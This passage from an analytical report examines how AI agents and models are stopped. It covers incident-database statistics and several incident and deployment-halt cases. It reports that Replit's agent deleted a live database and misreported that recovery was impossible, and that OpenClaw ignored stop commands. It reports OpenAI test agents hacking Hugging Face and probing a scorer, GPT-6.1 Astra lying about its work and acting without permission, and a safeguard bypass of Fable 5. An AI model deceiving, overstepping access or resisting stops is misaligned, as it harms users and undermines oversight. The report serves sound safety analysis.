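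The business platforms matter most for the subscription agent, because a company would probably build it on one. If a new invoice triggers the agent at two in the morning, nobody is watching, so the interruption rates from Claude Code don't apply. If the platform can only stop every agent at once, the manager might well hesitate, because saving one subscription would mean shutting down the sales and payroll departments' agents too.

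A count of documented controls can also make products look better than they are. The Index's whole entry on stopping Claude Code is that the user can pause or stop the agent at any time. This doesn't establish whether stopping the agent also stops its scheduled jobs and sub-agents, or what state it leaves behind.

The count can also make products look worse than they are, because a developer may have built a stop and never described it publicly. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks, from December 12, 2025 to January 11, 2026, to correct the draft entries. By publication, 23% had responded in some form, but only four of the 30 products had received substantive comments from their companies. The researchers still accept corrections through an online form. A company thinking of buying one of the four products without a documented stop could find out sooner whether it has one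 by starting a harmless job and trying to end it.

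## Incidents: what stopped agents and what did not

Documentation describes how a control should work, while accident reports can show whether anyone used it when something went wrong and whether it helped. Perez studied such reports in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI harms and near misses that the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains.

### How Perez classified the incidents

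Perez used the May 2026 version of the database, which contained 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Eighty were used to develop the classification rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 from the same reports, each without access to the other's answers.

The models judged whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez fixed these questions before the coding began. Perez registered the rules for settling disagreements later, after both models had finished and after reviewing their disagreements in 200 incidents, but before applying the rules to the full set. The first question ruled out 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

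The boundary between what counts as a stop and what does not is less firm than the totals make it appear. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, counts as a stop. A shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a child does not, because the harm was already complete, though that was also true when Uber suspended its tests.

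### What stopped the systems and what was missing

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%. In the other 241, an institution usually stopped it. Companies and other private bodies stopped 76, government agencies 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Only 32 of the 241, or 13%, were stopped by a technical cut-off that worked inside the system in real time, which is what most people picture when they hear "kill switch".

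Perez classified none of the 1,213 incidents as impossible to stop, but in 972 of them the system was not stopped. In 340 of those, somebody had a way to stop it and didn't use it. In the other 632, a way to stop it was possible but not in place. The missing element was legal or institutional in 506 of these and technical in 126.

American courts kept using COMPAS, software that predicts who will reoffend, after critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. The legal gap was that no institution had the job of suspending it. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 illustrates the technical gap. The car's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and preventing the crash would have required hazard detection that did not yet exist.

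### The pattern reverses for agentic systems

Perez also sorted the incidents by how autonomous the system was. The table combines the published counts and adds a column for unused stops, calculated from those counts by subtraction.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal element missing | Technical element missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
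| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 1,213 | 241 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

In 30 of the 35 cases where an agentic system had no stop, the missing element was technical. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps with little supervision, so the 30 include 15 vehicles, eight robots, one other system and only six software agents. A car that can't recognize a trailer has a different problem from an agent that keeps cancelling subscriptions after its user tells it to stop. Six cases are too few to establish what software agents usually lack.

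Unused stops may matter more. Nobody stopped the system in 82 agentic incidents, though somebody could have in 47 of them. Somebody could also have stopped the system in 190 of the 728 unstopped incidents that weren't agentic. If the counts are right, building a stop would have addressed less than half of the unstopped agentic incidents. Perez's rules raise the count of unused stops, because they include cases where the models disagreed about whether a stop was unused or absent and no other rule settled it. Most of the agentic incidents also involved physical harm, so this result too is largely about vehicles and robots.

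Agentic systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for non-agentic systems. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines pose greater risks. Perez classes only two incidents in the whole set as a system resisting a stop. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political theme into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is clear evidence of the resistance that theorists predict. The robotaxi, for example, may have driven off because it misread the traffic stop.

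### How far to trust the counts

The two models agreed on whether AI was central in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was possible in 60%. Adjusted for chance agreement, the 60% corresponds to a score of 0.32, which is low on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the classification of five.

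The finding that most systems were not stopped holds up well despite these errors. Among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically in every respect, 82.6% had no stop. The comparison by autonomy is weaker because the models agreed less often about autonomy than about stops. Perez also presents the split between legal and technical gaps by autonomy as exploratory, since it was not in the registered plan.

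The total of 506 legal gaps depends heavily on one rule, which classifies the missing stop as legal when someone spreads AI-generated content, such as a deepfake, through online platforms. Perez reasons that victims mainly lack a takedown duty and a remedy that works across borders. Someone could equally argue that they lack software that reliably screens out such content, and Perez accepts that none exists.

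Perez tested the rule by reversing the 78 cases in which it had settled a disagreement. Counting those as technical gaps would lower the legal share from 80% to 68%. But both models cited the rule in explaining 249 of the 506 legal gaps. Counting all of those as technical would lower the legal share to about 41% and reverse the overall finding. That assumption is extreme, because some of the 249 would probably count as legal gaps without the rule. Still, the ratio of 506 legal gaps to 126 technical gaps depends on how the gaps were defined as well as on the facts. The rule has little bearing on the agentic cases, which are mostly about vehicles and robots.

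The database also includes only incidents that people report. If the finance manager rejects a bad cancellation, nobody files a report. The 80% therefore applies only to publicly reported harms and near misses, and the share of all AI mistakes that people fail to stop could be much lower.

### Three software agents that did damage

Recent cases can supply some detail that six software agents in a database can't. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. In February 2026, the personal assistant OpenClaw began deleting a Meta researcher's email. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. At least two of these cases are too recent for Perez's data. According to *Incident 1542* (2026), the AI Incident Database created its entry for the OpenClaw case on June 18, after Perez's cutoff.

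| | Replit | OpenClaw | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | The customer, afterwards | The researcher, as it happened | Hugging Face during the attack; OpenAI saw early signs but missed the attack |
| Means of stopping | Instructions to the agent | Messages from a phone; ending the program on its computer | Cutting network access; ending OpenAI's test runs |
| How long it took | Nobody stopped the deletion | Until she reached the computer | About 58 hours at Hugging Face |
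| What carried on | The deletion, during a freeze on changes | The deletions, after repeated commands to stop | OpenAI's tests, for six more days |
| What was recovered | The data | Unclear | Systems and passwords, but not the copied files |

Cases like these can't show how often agents cause harm, because they became known for being dramatic. They also can't prove that a particular safeguard would have prevented the damage, since nobody reran the events with it in place. But a single case can disprove a general claim, such as the claim that telling an agent to ask first is enough.

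### Replit: a freeze that only the agent enforced

Jason Lemkin of the company SaaStr had declared a code freeze, so nobody was to change the live system. The agent deleted the live database despite the freeze and an order to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", which SFist (2025) reports from screenshots that Lemkin posted.

The means of rejecting an action failed. The freeze and the order to show changes were instructions to the agent, and apparently nothing outside the model enforced them. An approval gate in the harness would have held the deletion until Lemkin answered. Giving the agent a password that worked only on a test copy of the database would have prevented the deletion even if Lemkin had approved it by mistake.

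Lemkin then nearly lost data that could be recovered. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later posted that "the rollback did work" (reproduced by LatestLY). Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, so the exact method is uncertain, but the data still existed. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

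This was a failure of understanding that a company could easily repeat. If the subscription agent closed the wrong account, the manager might ask the agent whether the vendor could reopen it, because the agent answers at once, but she should ask the vendor. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that Replit's agent had also reportedly made up test results and data, which is another reason not to rely on an agent's description of damage it has caused.

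Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had begun automatically separating test databases from live ones. Replit also improved its rollback and developed a mode in which the agent only plans. Separating the databases is the most useful change because it doesn't depend on what the agent has in memory or what the user believes.

### OpenClaw: stop commands that did not stop it

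Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, had taken reasonable precautions. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks and had come to trust it on small tasks. She had also told it to confirm before acting.

Yue noticed the problem while it was happening, understood it and had the right to stop it, but she had no way to do so from where she was. The agent continued despite the repeated commands she sent from her phone. In a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, she wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". She stopped the agent by ending the program on that computer, which she could not have done from a train.

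It is unclear how many emails the agent deleted. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the number in the hundreds, but a machine wrote that summary. The AI Incident Database reports only that the agent tried to delete emails. Yue's post describes the agent quickly deleting her inbox, so it probably deleted some.

Yue said that the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, which condenses long conversations. Compaction can also erase boundaries a user has set in Claude Code. Weeks of testing may have missed the problem because a test inbox usually contains far less text than a real one and may never have filled the agent's memory.

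According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent apologized afterwards and promised it wouldn't happen again. The promise offers little protection, because it is one more piece of text that compaction can remove. A limit on deletions per hour, enforced by the email service, would survive compaction and would have given Yue time to reach her computer.

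### Hugging Face: two companies, each with half of the evidence

The July 2026 case involved many agents and two companies, and at first neither company knew the other was dealing with the same incident. OpenAI's technical report, published that August, describes several earlier warnings. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders linked it to a test of the models' hacking skills. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

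On July 5, responders investigated the failure of an internal service and found that agents had tampered with it. They took the service offline, repaired it and let the tests resume two days later. Incident-response leaders did not yet realize how significant it was that the agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

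OpenAI therefore had a warning and a means of stopping the test in June, but the people involved did not understand the warning and probably lacked clear authority to act on it. The company now plans to specify who may pause or terminate such activity, isolate systems and approve their return to service. Perez would presumably classify the June decision as a case where a stop was available but not used.

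Hugging Face couldn't stop the agents at their source. It could only shut them out of its own systems once it noticed them. By OpenAI's timeline, the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's live systems early on Saturday, July 11. Several security tools produced signals, but nobody raised their priority as they should have, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. An AI-assisted system that sorts alerts eventually connected the signals. Hugging Face cut the agents' network access on Monday, July 13, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC, about 58 hours after the first extraction.

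The weekend probably contributed to the delay. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company also rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords and access keys. It could not retrieve what the agents had copied, which included four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the test.

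Safety measures on other AI models slowed the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to use commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but they refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to an open model on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Anyone planning to use AI to investigate an agent should check beforehand that the model will do the work.

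### Tracing the agents and finishing the stop

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, while its tests were still running, but as a customer worried about its own data.

On July 19 at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, this time about activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and created a new administrator account. Responders spent some of that time working out what the alert meant. Five and a half hours may be quick for a human investigation, but an agent can do a lot in that time. An automatic pause, triggered by the alert and lifted by a person, would have halted the runs while responders investigated.

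The connection between the two incidents emerged almost by accident. On July 20, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them. If the agents' requests had carried an identifier that outsiders could trace to an operator, Hugging Face might have called OpenAI on the first day. But an agent trying to cheat on a test might remove the identifier, so the operator's network would have to attach it.

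Even with its resources, and treating the matter as an emergency, OpenAI needed ten days to find everything it had to stop. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of unreleased models involved. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had driven most of the attack. It then found one more version from the same family, which had seen little use, and shut it down on July 29. A business that runs a few agents has far less to search, but it may never have made a list of them.

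The evidence for this last stage comes mainly from OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers June 26 to July 13, while Fortune (2026) describes a narrower window starting July 7. Either way, the period they reviewed ends before the July 19 alert, so they can't confirm how OpenAI handled the shutdown.

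Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, but the outside reviewers concluded, as Perez recounts, that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Neither company needed to know which explanation was right before stopping the agents. A pause on June 27 would have delayed the test, and OpenAI could have resumed it once someone had worked out what the agents were doing. That is a good reason to pause a test run even on weak evidence.

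## Halting a deployment and redesigning the system: case reports

The models that OpenAI shut down after the Hugging Face attack were unreleased, so few people outside the company lost anything. It is harder to withdraw a model that customers already use or to abandon one just before launch. Developers have published conditions under which they would hold a model back, and a few recent cases show how such decisions work in practice.

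### When developers promise to hold back a model

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself. The policies of these three companies give more detail.

| Document | When the company would hold back | Who decides |
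|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | It can't keep severe risks below its thresholds | Each company |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | At "High" capability, no deployment without sufficient safeguards; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | A model reaches a critical capability level and the written case for its safety is inadequate | An internal governance body |
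| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Two scenarios that depend on what competitors do | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the company's trust |

In every row, the company itself judges whether it has met its own condition.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. None of these includes an agent misleading its user about what it has done. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, it said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging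 Face* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The new rules may well be better, but they do not bind OpenAI as a law would, because the company can rewrite them just as a model reaches their thresholds.

Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a delay only for "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic must also have either clear evidence that no competitor will soon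 have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match.

If Anthropic and one reckless competitor both develop such a model, neither condition holds, so the policy doesn't require a delay. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. The argument has some force, but every developer can make it, and it fits poorly with the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for competition. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

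One company's pause does not necessarily lead another to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its model work in August 2026, days after Anthropic had again said that its safeguards were good enough for it to keep up its pace.

### Three AI cases and one from aviation

The table compares three AI cases with the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, where the authorities had much more experience in halting a product and allowing it back into use.

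| | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | User feedback and internal monitoring | A report of a way around the safeguards | Alignment tests | Two similar crashes |
| Who decided | OpenAI | The US government; Anthropic extended the halt to all users | OpenAI | Aviation authorities |
| Speed | Rollback began three days after full release | Hours after the order | Before release | In the US, three days after the second crash |
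| What changed | OpenAI restored the earlier version and added launch checks | Anthropic added a classifier | OpenAI turned to later models | Software, wiring, manuals and training |
| What allowed a return | The update did not return | The government lifted its order after Anthropic had built the classifier | The model did not return | Each aircraft had to meet a public directive |

### The GPT-4o rollback

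On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it recognized the problem by Sunday, April 27. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day because the company wanted to avoid new faults.

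Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. The company had no specific launch test for flattery, and it went ahead. Afterwards, it said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment rather than a measurement.

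The rollback was fast largely because OpenAI still had a working earlier version and could restore it without anyone's permission and without repairing the update first.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: a dispute over the grounds

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a US government order to bar foreign nationals from using the models, which led it to withdraw both from everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees.

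The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. Every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

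If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The government's side is harder to assess because, as Perez notes, the government has not published the directive or disclosed a specific national-security finding. Anthropic adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

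Anthropic also objected that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases. Every developer's safeguards have such gaps, so the objection seems sound against a rule that any bypass justifies a recall, but it does not establish which bypasses would justify one.

### How the two models returned

The models returned in stages. On June 26, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products worldwide on July 1, with the cloud platforms to follow. Mythos 5 came back first even though it has fewer safeguards, probably because the government knew who would be using it.

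Anthropic repaired the system with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

According to Anthropic, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, so the company made its product somewhat worse to fix something it did not consider dangerous. The fix satisfied the government but did not settle who had been right. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce". The 99% figure applies to only one technique, and Anthropic expects people to find others.

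A lasting settlement would need an agreed way to tell a serious bypass from a minor one. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's description, the bypass in Amazon's report would score low on at least the first two criteria. Agreeing on a scale before the next dispute would help, but this one could be used to restrain the companies drafting it, so the government would need to accept it too.

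Perez calls the return a structured reopening, conditional on evidence. The same summer, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest at the government's request. The government's only leverage came from voluntary agreements. A delay before release disrupts customers less than a halt afterward, because nobody has yet built anything on the model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: stopping before release

On September 28, Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become worse than its predecessor in two respects: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools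 even when that might be unsafe.

These two faults are worse together. A subscription agent with both might cancel the accountants' program without asking and then leave the cancellation out of its report. The finance manager would lose both the chance to reject the cancellation and the information she needed to reverse it.

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behavior. Customers would presumably have paid partly for that persistence, so OpenAI gave up something valuable by holding the model back. But they could still use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched earlier that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

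Beaumont describes the decision as a delay, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model. Zeff reports that the company would work on the safety of future models instead. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Jain's statement included no figure for the bar. Outsiders can't tell whether a successor has cleared the same bar unless OpenAI publishes the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, the scores and the pass mark.

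Deception isn't one of the three capabilities in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI apparently stopped this release without the framework requiring it to. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes another check the company had already added with that model, an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. In 2025, OpenAI went ahead with a GPT-4o launch despite its testers' doubts, but in 2026 its researchers' doubts were enough to stop a release. That is encouraging, although test results supported the later doubts, which also came after a summer of bad publicity about agents.

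OpenAI has also halted training. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some frontier training for two weeks to isolate its systems better and expand monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. In September, it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization. Its condition for resuming, quoted by Beaumont, was to be "confident that we have additional safeguards", which only OpenAI can judge.

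### What the 737 MAX had to do to fly again

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, an automatic system relied on one faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the fleet keep flying and ordered airlines to add instructions for overriding the system to the flight manual. In a December 2018 analysis, which a House committee published a year later, the FAA estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the design. The second crash happened before Boeing had finished its fix.

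The FAA had relied on pilots to intervene instead of grounding the aircraft. The pilots could override the system, but they had to diagnose the fault amid several alarms and act within seconds. Anyone who defends keeping a faulty agent in service because a person can always step in is making a similar assumption.

China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. The US grounding lasted 20 months. In November 2020, the FAA issued a public directive setting the conditions each aircraft had to meet before it could return to service. Airlines had to install new software that compared two sensors and limited how often the system could act. They also had to change some wiring, revise the manual, test the sensors and make a test flight without passengers. Pilots needed new training. The FAA inspected newly built aircraft itself instead of delegating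 the job to Boeing, and European regulators did their own review before allowing flights in January 2021.

This is much stricter than anything in the AI cases. Outsiders could read the conditions, and a body other than the manufacturer decided whether each aircraft had met them. For Fable 5, the government lifted the order itself and had the safeguards tested, but it published no conditions in advance. OpenAI set the standard for its own two models, ran the tests and judged the results.

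The comparison has limits. Investigators could trace the crashes to one sensor and one piece of software, but nobody can yet identify the part of a model that makes it deceptive. A 20-month grounding would also outlast the commercial life of most models. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, so a developer will usually replace a faulty model rather than repair it. The conditions for a return to service should therefore apply to the behavior, so that any successor has to pass the tests its predecessor failed.

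### Whether dependence makes a halt too costly

People may come to depend on AI so heavily that nobody dares to stop it. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organizations need a plan. Dependence can also be personal. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored the older model for paying subscribers within days.

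The Fable 5 case only partly answers this worry. A government halted a model that, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people could use, and it stayed offline for 19 days. DW called the order potentially a major setback for Anthropic's plans to go public, although Fortune reported that the company filed to do so in October. But few businesses could have come to rely on Fable 5 in the three days it had been available, so halting it was an easier test than halting a model that had run payrolls for two years would be.

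All three AI cases had a fallback. ChatGPT users got the earlier GPT-4o, Anthropic's customers still had its other models, and OpenAI's customers had GPT-6 Astra. A fallback also reduces the evidence a company needs before it stops an agent. Suppose a fault in the subscription agent would do $100,000 of damage a day if it were real, and doing without the agent would cost $10,000 a day. Halting makes sense only if the fault is at least 10% likely. If the finance staff can take over with a spreadsheet for $1,000 a day, a 1% likelihood is enough. Companies that keep a fallback can act on weak early evidence, which is often all they have.

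A second AI model is the easiest fallback to arrange, but the same halt may affect it. Anthropic argued in its defense that rival models could do what Fable 5 had done, and a government that took this argument seriously might restrict those models too. Perez's proposed reforms therefore include fallbacks that don't depend on AI. These are harder to maintain, because the finance staff would need to review some licenses by hand every few months to stay in practice, even while the agent was working well.

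Narrower halts also reduce the disruption. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded only the 171 or so aircraft with the same kind of panel, and less than three weeks later it approved an inspection that let each one fly again. Fable 5's new classifier is narrower still, because it blocks individual requests while the model stays in service. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, it could have kept the models running for Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider such controls, though these would require users to prove who they are.

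A narrow halt works only if people know what to stop. In 2024 the FAA knew which panel had failed, but in March 2019 it did not yet fully understand the crashes, so grounding the whole fleet was right. It seems best to start with a halt broad enough to cover the plausible causes and narrow it as evidence arrives, provided somebody is responsible for narrowing it. Fallbacks and narrower halts are a good reply to the objection, with these qualifications, but companies have to prepare them in advance.

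### Whole models and single agents

All three AI cases concern a whole model, and two of them have little to do with agents. GPT-4o's fault was in how it conversed with users, and the government feared that people would misuse Fable 5, not that it would act on its own. Only GPT-6.1 Astra had faults in how it behaved as an agent, and OpenAI stopped it before any customer's agent was running on it. These cases therefore provide no evidence on whether a developer can withdraw a model from thousands of working agents without leaving their jobs half-finished.

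Restoring a model can also cause problems for agents that run on it. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a return to normal, because the safeguards and terms of access had changed. A company whose subscription agent ran on Fable 5 would have had to retest it in case the new classifier blocked requests that used to work.

Passing blocked requests to a weaker model raises a problem specific to agents. A person in a chat sees the notice that the model has changed and can judge the answer accordingly. When an agent works overnight, Opus 4.8 may do one step of its plan and Fable 5 the next, with nobody awake to read the notice. If the weaker model misreads a vendor's terms, the stronger one may build on the mistake. The harness could guard against this by pausing the run whenever the model changes, at least before any action the company can't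 undo.
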